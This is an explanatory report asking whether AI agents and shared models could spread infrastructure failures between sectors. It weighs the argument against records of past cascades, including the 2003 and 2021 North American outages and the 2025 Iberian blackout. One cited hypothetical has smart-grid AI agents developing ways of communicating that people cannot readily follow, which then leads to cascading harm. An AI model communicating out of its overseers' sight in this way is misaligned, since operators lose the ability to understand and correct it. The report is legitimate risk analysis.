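# Could AI agents working across infrastructure sectors spread failures that used to stay within one?

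## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot easily do without, such as electricity, water, payments, freight and telecommunications. Different organisations run these services, mostly with their own equipment, staff and control rooms. In the past few years, a number of researchers have argued that artificial intelligence will weaken this separation. Companies in many industries are buying AI products built on the same few models, and some of these products can now take actions as well as give advice. They worry that a fault in one of these models will damage several services, where an older kind of fault would have affected only one.

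### Sectors and control systems

A sector is a group of organisations providing one kind of essential service. The US government counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*.

An electricity operator runs a region's high-voltage lines. Sensors in its substations report voltages, currents and the position of each circuit breaker to a control room, where staff can remotely open or close a breaker or ask a power station for more output. A control system carries these readings and commands. In this industry, it is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Engineers class it as operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing.

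When a shopper presents a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the shop's bank and the payment network to the bank that issued the card, which sends back an approval or refusal within seconds. The network's control system is the software its staff use to watch this traffic, reroute it around a broken link, or cut off a bank that is sending faulty messages. The system controls only messages and has no breakers to open, but a wrong command can still stop shops from selling.

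These two control systems can be siloed, meaning that they exchange no commands and little or no data. The grid's operators cannot decline a card payment, for example. The payment network still depends on the grid, though, because its data centre runs on electricity.

### Four kinds of dependency

One service depends on another when it needs the other in order to work, and the dependency is mutual when each needs the other. The usual classification comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), who distinguished physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependencies in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They had in mind events such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis. Penn State World Campus reprints excerpts that include an example of each type of dependency.

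A physical dependency exists when one infrastructure needs the material output of another. For example, a railway and a coal-fired power station each supply something the other needs to function. In a cyber dependency, one infrastructure needs information from another, as with the SCADA systems that control power grids or the computer systems that manage the flow of railcars.

Geographic dependency comes only from shared location. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, a fire or explosion there can damage electricity, telecommunications and road transport together, even though the traffic on the bridge doesn't affect the current in the line or the signals in the cable. Logical dependency covers all other dependencies. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads fill up, so the oil business affects the roads through people's decisions.

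Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, added a description of where each kind of dependency operates. Physical dependencies act through transfers of resources and equipment, cyber dependencies through data that reaches operations and control systems, and logical dependencies at the level of management. The logical category is the least clearly defined of the four. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, call it a residual, catch-all concept that can overlap with the others. For example, gas and water pipes under one street are linked geographically by being close together and logically by rules about spacing and repair.

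An AI system could fit into this scheme in more than one place. Software that reads data in one sector and acts on it in another creates a cyber dependency. Two operators that use the same AI model are harder to classify, because nothing need pass between them. They are most like the cable and the power line, with the model in place of the bridge. When software takes over decisions that managers used to make, such as what to buy when a price changes, the existing logical dependency remains, but a person no longer makes the decision.

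### Models, agents and older automation

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many tasks and used in many products. Large language models, which interpret and produce text, are the familiar example. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* similarly describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. Some writers use "foundation model" to mean roughly the same thing. This matters for infrastructure because one vendor's product for scheduling lorries and another's for handling bank customers' complaints can use the same model.

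An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over several steps, taking actions through software tools. National cyber security agencies describe agents similarly in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance covers systems that combine a language model with tools, outside data, memory and planning functions, and that often act without continuous human intervention. Suppose an electricity company asks an agent to restore supply to a district with the repair crews on shift. The agent might look up the fault reports, query a weather service and draft a schedule. If it has write access, meaning permission to change settings or issue commands rather than only read data, it might also send the crews out.

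Infrastructure has relied on automation for decades. A protective relay opens a breaker when the current passes a set value and does nothing else. An engineer can list most of the ways it might fail, such as a wrong setting, a stuck contact or a dead sensor. A payment network's rule for refusing a card above its limit is similar. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* says that governance frameworks assumed deterministic systems whose failure modes could be listed, whereas an AI system's behaviour comes from statistical inference and depends on patterns in data that may shift.

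An agent also differs from a relay in its reach. Nobody fixes its sequence of steps in advance, so what it can affect depends on the tools and permissions people have given it. Unlike a relay, an agent with the right login can place an order with a haulage firm. ASIS International quotes the agencies' conclusion that as organisations give agents more authority and scope, the combined risks become harder to "predict, observe, and contain". The contrast has limits, though. Relays also misoperate, sometimes in batches when somebody copies a bad setting from one to the next, and plenty of AI in infrastructure only produces forecasts and cannot act on them.

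### The five premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Past failures mostly stayed within one sector or one operator.
2. They did so because control systems were separate.
3. General-purpose agents and shared models will work in several sectors.
4. This gives errors routes between sectors that did not exist before.
5. Existing limits, technical and organisational, will not stop those errors.

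If all five are true, failures of a sort that used to stay within one sector can be expected to reach several.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) comes closest to a full statement of the argument, though it is about environmental harm and covers infrastructure only briefly. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, published this expert assessment as part of a government-funded project on systemic and existential risks of AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker warn that putting AI into infrastructure may let a local disruption set off cascading failures across "previously disconnected domains". A technical fault, a cyberattack or an algorithm that meets data unlike its training data could start a disturbance that spreads quickly because the AI is tightly coupled to essential services. Otherwise unconnected sectors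 could also suffer correlated failures because a few companies supply the models and platforms. And AI systems with different objectives could interact in ways that nobody predicted.

The argument is clearly stated, but the evidence for it is thin. Schön and colleagues carried out a narrative literature review, for which the first author alone selected the sources, and interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies. They describe the interviews as illustrations, not primary evidence. One interviewee described AI at work in exploration, marketing, transport, refineries and leak detection, all within oil and gas. The same person had seen requests from data centres for direct gas connections, which would make AI physically dependent on gas but involve no AI error. Schön and colleagues also assume that the domains used to be disconnected, and they offer no record of past failures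 to show that this kept trouble contained.

Other papers focus on shared models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that minor defects in a foundation model can spread through the many settings that use it, and that the effects could compound as AI enters external networks and infrastructure. This covers premises 3 and 4 in general terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is more specific and mostly about finance. It argues that when several firms deploy agents trained on overlapping data and similar models, the agents may settle on similar strategies without colluding, which may make market moves faster and larger. It also warns that critical functions may all come to depend on a few cloud and model providers. The herding it describes occurs among firms in one industry, so applying it to freight or electricity requires a further step in the argument.

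*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a more dramatic, hypothetical version set in a smart grid, an electricity network where software continually adjusts supply and demand. AI agents manage loads and forecasts locally, without overall coordination. They develop ways of communicating that people cannot readily follow, and then an unforeseen disturbance upsets the arrangement. The harm spreads to financial markets and to supplies of water and goods. However, the agents work only in the grid, and much of the damage beyond it spreads through disrupted production and logistics, as it would in a blackout that involved no AI.

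Premise 2, that separate control systems contained failures, has received the least attention of the five. *AI's butterfly effect*, an essay on the business writer Faisal Hoque's website, states it most plainly: "When AI is siloed, failures are contained." But the silos in that essay are departments and tools inside a company. The closest equivalent for infrastructure is in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), which says that operators historically secured infrastructure on the assumption that its networks were segmented. This describes what designers assumed but doesn't establish what actually stopped failures.

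### What would refute each premise

Splitting the argument into premises is useful because each one needs its own support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for much larger catastrophes, since evidence for one step between a first failure and a final outcome does not carry over to the rest. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are not really independent, since agents can hardly open routes between sectors if they never work in more than one. That would raise the figure somewhat, but all five together would still be less likely than any one alone.

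The first two premises are about the past, and the warning about the future depends on the other three. If either of the first two is false, the story about silos is wrong, but AI might still make matters worse than they already are.

A count of incidents could refute premise 1 if it showed that a large share of the failures that began in one sector caused failures in another. A few famous cases would not be enough, because the premise is only that failures "mostly" stayed within one sector. A regulator that logs only its own industry's faults will miss their effects on other sectors, so a low count may only reflect incomplete records. Premise 1 could also be true but not very reassuring, if the few failures that do spread cause most of the damage.

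Premise 2 could be false because control systems were never as separate as people suppose, or because they were separate but something else contained the failures. For example, if a storm blacks out a town and card payments continue, the reason may be that the payment network's data centre has a diesel generator. The generator is a buffer, a reserve that lets a service continue for a time without what it depends on. The best evidence would come from comparing how often failures spread between operators with siloed control systems and between similar operators with linked ones. If the rates were about the same, that would be strong evidence against premise 2.

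Premise 3 is a forecast with a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, operators in several sectors use products built on the same model. In the strong form, a single agent works in two sectors, for example by booking freight and also paying for it. Evidence that operators prefer specialised models, made for one site, would count against both forms. Two waste-industry experts gave Schön and colleagues evidence of this kind. One described a model trained at one sorting facility that did not succeed at another nearby, and the other's company had moved away from trying to build one universal model for all kinds of waste. Those models were for recognising rubbish, so the finding may not apply to language models at all. Premise 3 would also be much weaker if agents were used only for office work and had no influence over anything that keeps a service running.

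Premise 4 is hard to meet because it requires routes that "did not exist before". Sectors already share cloud providers, software suppliers and telephone lines. If every route that an agent opens runs along one of these, AI only adds traffic to old routes, which might still be dangerous but is a different claim. For shared models, the refuting evidence would be that the same model, given different tasks in different sectors, fails in different ways and at different times. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because an agent that passes an error on would produce a propagated failure, while one flaw that affects several operators separately would be a common-mode failure.

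Premise 5 would be false if agents made serious errors, in realistic tests or in service, and existing limits kept those errors inside one operator. These limits include boundaries between networks, read-only access, human approval for risky commands, and old relays that trip regardless of software commands. Containing one error would prove little, since another could spread through a single open route. But the limits don't have to be perfect, as long as failures cross between sectors no more often than they do now. Because premise 5 is about existing limits, it could be true today and become false once operators add better ones.

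## How often have infrastructure failures crossed from one sector to another?

Testing the first premise requires a list of failures across many sectors, which regulators rarely keep. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, instead used news reports to build a database of serious infrastructure disruptions worldwide, which they updated daily. It held more than 2,375 incidents when *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) looked for patterns in the European ones, and more than 4,500 when *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) did so again with data up to June 2009. Such a list can only grow, but its near doubling between papers published a year apart suggests that the totals depend a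 good deal on how much effort goes into collecting.

### Where cascades begin

A propagated failure, or cascade, is a failure in one system that causes a failure in another through a dependency or a connection. The European data in the 2009 paper covered 1,749 failures in 29 countries, 95 per cent of them after 2000. Luiijf and colleagues treated a failure as part of a cascade if an earlier failure had caused it, and then identified the sector where the cascade began. Sixty per cent of the cascades began in energy, 28 per cent in telecoms and the internet, 5 per cent in transport and 3 per cent in water. Energy failures that set off a cascade disrupted an average of 2.06 other services, and telecoms failures that did so disrupted 1.86.

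Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, similarly analysed 830 incident reports from the Netherlands. The same two sectors started the most cascades, but their shares were closer. Energy started just over 47 per cent, telecoms and the internet 44 per cent, and transport 3.2 per cent. Energy's share may have been lower because the Dutch transmission grid is more reliable than those of some other countries. Power cuts took down telecoms, but telecoms failures did not usually cause power cuts.

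Van Eeten and colleagues found that cascades were not rare, that they followed a small number of routes out of energy and telecoms, and that most stopped quickly. They disagreed with most of the view, held by many experts at the time, that cascades were rare, potentially catastrophic and very hard to predict. They also found no sign of a wide array of previously unknown dependencies. They thought this weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure.

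Premise 1 is about what fraction of all failures spread, and neither "not rare" nor the percentages above give that fraction. The percentages show only where the cascades began. If a country had 1,000 power cuts in a year and only ten spread, energy could still account for 60 per cent of its cascades. The small shares for transport and water are also ambiguous, because failures in those sectors may seldom spread, or the news media may have reported fewer of them. The Dutch work rules out the idea that crossing between sectors was a freak event, but it is compatible with most failures having stayed within one sector.

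According to both European papers, cascades through mutual dependency are also rare in the data. For example, a power cut might disable the telephone network, and the grid's engineers would then struggle to restore power because they could not communicate with their substations. The Italian blackout of 2003 is the best-known suggested example. Such cascades may really be rare, but the telephone failure's effect on the grid is also hard for a journalist to see, because from outside it looks only like a power cut that took longer than usual to fix.

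### How far they travel

Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, summarise statistics from media reports showing that cascades mostly cross from one sector to another but rarely reach an infrastructure four or five steps from where they began. This makes sense because cascades tend to start in electricity or telecoms, which nearly everybody buys directly, so a failure in either can hit many services at the first step.

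One example is a telecoms failure in Rome in 2004. A pipe carrying water to the cooling plant at a major telecommunications site broke and flooded the site. Several circuits failed, including the main power supply. The water also stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Repairs then required shutting down the cooling plant, and some equipment overheated.

Fiumicino airport had to close check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices had delays, a news agency had trouble sending data, and many people could not make calls on fixed or mobile phones. ACEA, the company that distributes Rome's electricity, lost remote monitoring and control of its network. The failure reached each of these services directly from the flooded site. ACEA's loss is the most interesting because the failure spread from telecoms to energy, which is the less common direction.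 Stergiopoulos and colleagues mention no blackout, so ACEA's customers may not have noticed anything.

A failure can affect several countries while taking only one step between sectors. In December 2006 an earthquake off southern Taiwan damaged submarine cables that carried telephone calls and internet traffic for much of East and Southeast Asia. The effects reached Hong Kong, Japan, China, Singapore and South Korea, and disrupted transactions on international financial markets, a single step from telecoms to finance.

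### What happens after a large power cut

Other researchers have traced the consequences of a few big outages. In *The Next Step*, Zimmerman and Restrepo (2005) developed measures of how the North American blackout of August 2003 and a wider collection of power cuts affected other sectors. They thought such measures were useful but hard to produce because little data was available.

*Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* (2007) compares the 2003 blackout with the Quebec ice storm of 1998 and three Florida hurricanes of 2004. It uses media reports and official reviews to rate the knock-on failures in each by how serious they were and how widely people felt them. In all five events, the most significant effects included those on water systems, road transport, health services (including hospitals), and heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings.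 Telecoms and finance are not among these four, although they are the first concern in most writing about AI and infrastructure.

These five events cannot give a rate either, because the researchers chose them for their size. They do show how premise 1 could be true but not very reassuring, since a few events this large can do more harm than a great many faults that stay within one company. After Hurricane Sandy hit the United States in 2012, about 50 deaths were associated with long power cuts and cold weather.

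The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a more recent case. The grid collapsed within seconds at 12:33 Spanish time, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Electric trains stopped, some in open country, and underground railways had to evacuate their passengers. Many card terminals went dead at once, and shops asked for cash. Mobile networks held up better at first because many masts have batteries, but coverage got worse during the afternoon as the batteries ran down. Power returned region by region through the evening and night, reaching nearly all customers by the next morning, but rail services took longer to recover.

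Rail, payments and telecoms all failed in the blackout because of the same loss of electricity, but at different speeds. Some failures probably came indirectly, through another sector. A shop with its own generator, for example, could keep its card terminal on but still be unable to take cards once its phone or broadband connection had gone. Mostly, though, the blackout resembled the cascades in the Dutch database, in which electricity failed first and the services that depend on it failed next. It was far larger than most of them and reached several sectors within hours, through well-known dependencies.

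### What the news leaves out

News reports are a poor sample of failures, and they can bias estimates in either direction. Journalists are more likely to write about a power cut that closes an airport than about one that only darkens a few streets, so cascades will be over-represented. The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 failures occur and 50 of them spread to another sector. If reporters cover all 50 but only one in ten of the other 950, the database will contain 145 incidents, and about a third of them will be cascades, compared with 5 per cent of all failures.

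Some other cascades are missing from the records because they are local or brief. *Controlling Cascading Failure* (Little, 2002) considers how a hole opening in a street might break several buried pipes at once. If a broken pipe started a fire and the water main had also broken, firefighters might lack the water to put it out, and the fire could do more harm than the hole. Such an event involves several services, but it might get one paragraph in a local paper or none. If a network fault stops card payments for ten minutes, it may be over before anyone has written about it.

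Prevented failures are missing for a different reason. When a bank's generator starts during a power cut, the bank has nothing to report, so the database records the power cut as a failure of electricity alone. That is correct for premise 1, because the failure did stay in one sector. But the entry doesn't show why it stayed there, so a count of contained failures cannot support premise 2.

Causes are often missing as well. ITPro's *Why cyber attacks on critical national infrastructure are such a huge threat* notes that firms can be reluctant to disclose incidents, and that an outsider may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. In this context it mentions the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which investigators later attributed to excessive voltage that made generators disconnect one after another. Few incidents get an investigation of that size. For most of the others, database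 compilers have to rely on what a company told a reporter on the day. If the company did not mention that its supplier had failed first, the database will record a cascade as two separate failures.

Official reports avoid some of these problems. National authorities in Europe have to report large telecoms failures to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. For 2012, 18 countries reported 79 significant incidents and nine countries reported none. Of these incidents, 37 per cent affected 112, the European emergency number, so about 29 telecoms failures that year reached, or at least touched, the emergency services. This is one of the few actual rates available, and it is high. Ambulances may still run normally when 112 fails, so these could be counted as telephone failures only, but the effect is the same for someone who needs an ambulance and cannot call one.

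The figure also applies only to large failures. According to Dark Reading, the reporting rules used a sliding scale: a failure lasting an hour counted only if it affected at least 15 per cent of users. A failure that stopped card payments across a country for forty minutes would not have qualified. There is no reason to think small failures reach the emergency services as often as large ones.

ENISA now publishes incident data that include root cause, duration and the number of users affected, and a single incident can belong to several sectors. This makes it much easier to count incidents that hit more than one sector, but telling whether one sector's failure caused the other's takes further analysis. A storm that brings down both power lines and phone masts affects the same two sectors as a power cut that disables the masts, but only the power cut is a cascade.

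Buch, Kreibich and Cominola (2026), in *Developing an impact database of climate-related damage to critical infrastructure*, call the lack of free and consistent information on disruptions a main challenge. They are building a European database to fill the gap, using language models to extract incidents from scientific papers and newspaper articles. It will cover two decades of floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires, so it will not help much with technical faults, which are the closest past equivalent to an error by an AI system.

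### Which version of the first premise survives

The European figures are also old, ending in 2009, when few people paid by phone. Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* gives several reasons why cascades should have become a greater risk. Services are now built on other services, as mobile payments are on mobile networks. Some dependencies are easy to overlook, such as the electricity grid's need for precise time signals. Operators are under more pressure to be efficient than their publicly owned predecessors were. Households and businesses also have no "plan B" for a long disruption.

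The UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), the UN's disaster risk office and Sciences Po in Paris also raise concerns in a joint report about hidden digital dependencies, which they say standard risk assessments tend to overlook. This can be true even if van Eeten and colleagues were right to reject a similar-sounding view, because a dependency that has never caused a failure will not appear in any collection of news reports. However, the joint report is meant to help people prepare for such failures and does not predict how often they will happen.

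Part of the disagreement about premise 1 is over what counts as crossing. If one shop losing its card terminal is a payments failure, then practically every power cut crosses into finance, and the premise is false. Crossings are much less common if the payment network itself has to stop working. This second meaning is closer to what people have in mind when they warn about AI, and by it most failures likely did stay within one sector, though nobody has a sound figure for how many.

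Failures in electricity and telecoms were regularly spreading to other sectors by the early 2000s, so sectors were not effectively cut off from one another before AI. Schön and colleagues' phrase "previously disconnected domains" poorly describes these two sectors. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that few recorded cascades began outside energy and telecoms and few went further than a step or two.

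That narrower version also suggests what a new kind of failure would look like. If an AI agent at an electricity company made a mistake that blacked out a city and stopped its trains, the cause would be new, but the failure would have spread by one of the oldest routes. It would be much harder to find a past case of an error that began in a freight company's booking software and ended in a power cut.

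## Was it separate control systems that stopped failures from spreading?

If most failures stayed within one sector, the reason, according to premise 2, was that the sectors had separate control systems. This is hard to test, because organisations with separate control systems usually also had separate wires and staff, and their own batteries. When a failure didn't spread from one organisation to another, any of these could have been the reason.

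The best evidence comes from two large North American grid failures that official inquiries reconstructed in detail. On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that about 50 million people lived in the affected area. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

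In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas wells across Texas and neighbouring states. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost electricity, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the power cuts. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC).

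### What else can stop a failure

A buffer stops a failure by keeping a service going until its normal supply returns. During the 2021 cold spell, grid operators cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, a practice called load shedding. Two transmission companies north of Texas first contacted the gas businesses on their lines. They either left those sites connected or checked that they had their own generators, so that a power cut would not stop the gas. Buffers can fail along with the supply they back up, as happened at the flooded telecoms site in Rome.

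Protective relays stop a failure from spreading by automatically disconnecting a line or a machine. In 2003 the lines between New York and New England tripped as power surged across them, and most of New England kept its electricity. South-western Connecticut stayed connected to New York and lost power. But relays are there to protect equipment, and disconnecting a machine to protect it can make the grid's problem worse. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, relays disconnect the generators to prevent damage, which leaves the grid even shorter of power.

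With physical separation, a disturbance has either no wire to travel along or one that carries it poorly. Most of a North American grid runs on alternating current, with all the generators turning in step, so a disturbance in one place reaches the others almost at once. Québec connects to its neighbours mainly through ties that convert the power to direct current and back, and sudden disturbances pass through these less readily. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, this is why Québec escaped the 2003 blackout, except for a small part of its load that drew power from Ontario over alternating-current lines.

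The disadvantage is that direct-current ties cannot give instant help when a power station fails. Separation worsened the power shortage in Texas in 2021. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) through its ties. Two grid operators to the north and east, SPP and MISO, had ordinary connections to regions with milder weather, and imports from the east peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. At the worst point, ERCOT had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand, while SPP and MISO together cut off 3,418 MW. ERCOT had also lost more generation than either SPP or MISO, so its isolation explains only part of the difference.

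Human operators can also stop a failure if they notice it in time. ERCOT's staff ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Power stations kept failing, and the frequency fell so low that, if it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid. The staff ordered more cuts, and the frequency rose back above that level after a little over four minutes.

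The last rival explanation is that physical processes are slow. Gas wells began to fail on about 7 February, but the loss did not always reach power stations immediately. Pipeline companies had packed extra gas into their pipes and could draw on storage, and pressure in a long pipe falls gradually. The extra gas was a buffer, but even without it the shortage would have taken some time to arrive. When electricity is cut off, there is almost no such delay.

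Stergiopoulos and colleagues roughly estimate how the impact of a failure grows over time. For each dependency, they ask infrastructure owners to estimate the worst impact, I, on a scale from 1 to 9, and when it would arrive, T, on a ten-step scale from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. The impact at an earlier step t is then I^(t/T) if the harm grows slowly at first, I × t/T if it grows steadily, and I × log_T(t) if it grows rapidly at first.

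Suppose a failure would reach an impact of 9 after two weeks (step 8). After 12 hours (step 4), its impact would be 3, 4.5 or 6, depending on the type of growth. A repair crew that finished within 12 hours would avoid between a third and two-thirds of the harm on this scale. These are owners' estimates rather than measurements, but they show that a slow failure may end before it does much damage, whether or not anyone has linked the control systems.

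### What would tell the explanations apart

Two kinds of event would help to distinguish between these explanations. One is a failure that stops between operators whose control systems are linked, because separate control cannot be what stopped it. The other is a failure that spreads between operators whose control systems are separate, which would show that separation was not enough to stop it.

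Failures commonly spread between sectors that have no control link. No such link connected Spain's power stations to its card terminals or railway signals, but the 2025 blackout stopped card payments and trains within minutes. Most recorded cascades that began with a loss of electricity probably spread this way, since a train stops when it loses power even if it receives no data from the grid.

In the 2003 blackout, nearly all of Québec kept its power, but the small part connected to Ontario by ordinary lines lost it. One company runs most of Québec's grid, so a difference in control systems is unlikely to explain this, and the type of line explains it much better.

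Failures that stopped despite linked control are harder to find, but one case involving the grid operators SPP and MISO comes close. Their grids were physically connected, and the two organisations exchanged information and had a joint operating agreement. On 16 February 2021 the loss of a major line left MISO's grid at risk of a wider collapse, so MISO cut back the power crossing its territory to SPP. SPP then had to cut off 2,718 MW of its own demand for part of a three-hour period, and reconnected those customers when the imports returned. MISO's problem reached SPP as a limited cut that staff could reverse, and neither grid collapsed.

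Both organisations run electricity grids, so this case isn't direct evidence about failures between sectors. No case of two sectors with linked controls is as well documented, partly because few sectors have ever linked them. There is also no comparison of the rates at which failures spread with and without such links, though one would settle the question. The case still shows that operators can contain a failure without keeping their control systems separate.

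### Gas and electricity in Texas

In some cases separation made things worse. In Texas, gas-fired power stations needed fuel from wells, processing plants and pipelines, many of which took electricity from the grid. The gas and electricity control systems were separate, so neither ERCOT, the grid operator, nor the gas companies could operate the other's equipment.

When ERCOT ordered load shedding, local utilities chose which circuits to switch off. They had lists of customers to keep connected, such as hospitals and police stations, but FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed were not on these lists or otherwise protected. The cuts meant to save the grid therefore shut down some of the sites that supplied its fuel. ERCOT did not carry out the shedding itself, so it had not expected this.

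One of the utilities was Oncor, which supplies West Texas. On the eve of the storm, its list included 35 gas facilities, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). By the end of the week, Oncor had added 168 more. A gas company could have asked for protection by submitting a form with an address and contact details. Oncor's chief executive told state lawmakers that his company had no way to know where the unregistered sites were. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram blamed the missing registrations on the gas companies and on the state regulator, which had not made them file the form.

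Other people learned of the problem quickly. DeAnn Walker, who then chaired the state's electricity regulator, said she briefed the governor's office about it on 15 February, the day the cuts began. She said power cuts were forcing gas facilities to close and cutting off fuel to power stations, according to E&E News' *Documents reveal natural gas chaos in Texas blackouts*. After a cold spell in 2011, an official inquiry had already named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads.

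The importance of the missing registrations is easy to exaggerate. FERC and NERC attributed 44.2 per cent of the outages and other reductions in output at power stations across the whole region to freezing equipment at the stations, and 27.3 per cent to gas supply problems. These figures make it doubtful that Texas would have had only "minor disruptions" if it had kept the gas supply on, as James Cisarik, who chaired the Texas Energy Reliability Council, told lawmakers, according to The Texas Tribune.

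Power cuts were also only one cause of the gas shortage. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58 per cent of the fall in gas production. Loss of electricity caused 23.5 per cent, or 21.5 per cent by another figure in the same report. Part of that came from storm damage to power lines, and the inquiry could not tell how much came from load shedding. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60 per cent had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before any load shedding.

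Loss of power caused 15 per cent of the fall in gas processing on 14 February, before load shedding began, and 21 per cent on 17 February. Load shedding can't explain the whole increase of six percentage points, because the weather was also damaging power lines. But the increase suggests a feedback that worsened a shortage already under way, which Stergiopoulos and colleagues would call an escalating failure. Separate control systems did not prevent this feedback, and the lack of shared information helped to cause it.

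### What the neighbours could not see in 2003

The 2003 blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. In little more than half an hour that afternoon, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines because it had not kept trees away from them. Its alarm system had failed and had no backup, and its computer support staff had no effective procedure for keeping the control room informed. The operators could have reduced the strain by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but they did not know they needed to. The cascade of failures became unstoppable soon after 4 p.m., about an hour after the first of the three lines failed.

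MISO, which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, might have noticed what FirstEnergy's staff had missed. It used a state estimator, software that works out the condition of a whole network from many measurements. But the software had no live data from an important line belonging to a neighbouring company, Dayton Power and Light. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that this gap kept MISO from recognising FirstEnergy's trouble earlier and offering help. MISO was also using out-of-date readings to monitor flows that it should have monitored in real time.

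Coordination was poor elsewhere as well. MISO and PJM, its counterpart to the east, had no joint procedure for handling a problem that one of them spotted in the other's area near their boundary. FirstEnergy's staff did not adequately tell the operators of neighbouring systems about the emergency at FirstEnergy. A failure that had taken about an hour to develop in Ohio therefore surprised operators across much of the northeast.

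Better data might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force also blamed overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage problems, and MISO would still have had to persuade FirstEnergy to act. The slow early stage should have protected the neighbours, but it was little use to people who couldn't see what was happening.

### Commands and information

A siloed control system blocks commands and, usually, most information. These two kinds of blocking have quite different effects, but people who say that silos kept failures contained rarely specify which one they mean.

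Blocking commands stops anyone in one organisation from operating another's equipment, so a bank clerk's mistake doesn't open a breaker at a substation. If information is blocked too, an organisation cannot see another's condition or needs. To avoid the trouble in Texas, Oncor needed a better list of which sites to leave on, and the gas companies did not need any control over its breakers.

Texas's Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021, required a map of the state's electricity supply chain, updated every year, and rules for designating gas facilities as critical. It also required a communication system between critical sites, ERCOT and the electricity regulator. These measures dealt with sharing information and did not give gas and electricity companies control of each other's equipment.

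Grid operators can exchange information freely and still keep control separate. On the evening of 16 February 2021, MISO asked neighbouring operators to let it send more power from its northern area to its southern one, raising the limit from 3,000 to 3,700 MW. The neighbours studied the request for about 20 minutes and told MISO they could not agree, because it would have meant further cuts to MISO's own imports from the east. MISO instead cut off 700 MW of demand in its southern area. The neighbours had enough information to judge the request, and MISO could not override them.

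The argument about AI requires only that blocking commands between sectors was protective. The danger it describes is a mistaken action in one sector reaching equipment or services in another. If nobody could issue a command across the boundary, that kind of error could not cross it, however much or little each side could see of the other. Someone who believes premise 2 can therefore accept that missing information did harm in Texas and Ohio. These cases refute the broader claim that silos made infrastructure safer in every way, but not the narrower claim about commands.

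Barriers that block bad commands also block good ones. At the time of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's main agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked the authority to give it orders. The Task Force thought MISO should have told FirstEnergy to return its system to a safe state anyway. If MISO had known enough to give that order and FirstEnergy had obeyed, a command from outside might have prevented the blackout.

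False information can cause the same damage as a bad command if a machine acts on it without checking. In February 2021, ice in an instrument line at a Texas coal plant produced a false reading of high water in the boiler's steam drum, and the unit shut down while generating 577 MW. That failure stayed within one plant's equipment. But if one sector's systems reacted automatically to another's readings, a false reading in one could cause a failure in the other. Blocking information between sectors would then also have helped contain failures, although the argument does not depend on this.

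### How much credit separate control deserves

There is very little direct evidence that separate control systems stopped failures from spreading by blocking commands, because a wrong command that cannot reach another sector leaves nothing there for an investigator to find. It is reasonable to believe that the separation had some effect, since a command cannot do harm where nobody can send it. The size of the effect depends on how often operators issued wrong commands that would have damaged a neighbouring sector had they reached it, and nobody has counted those.

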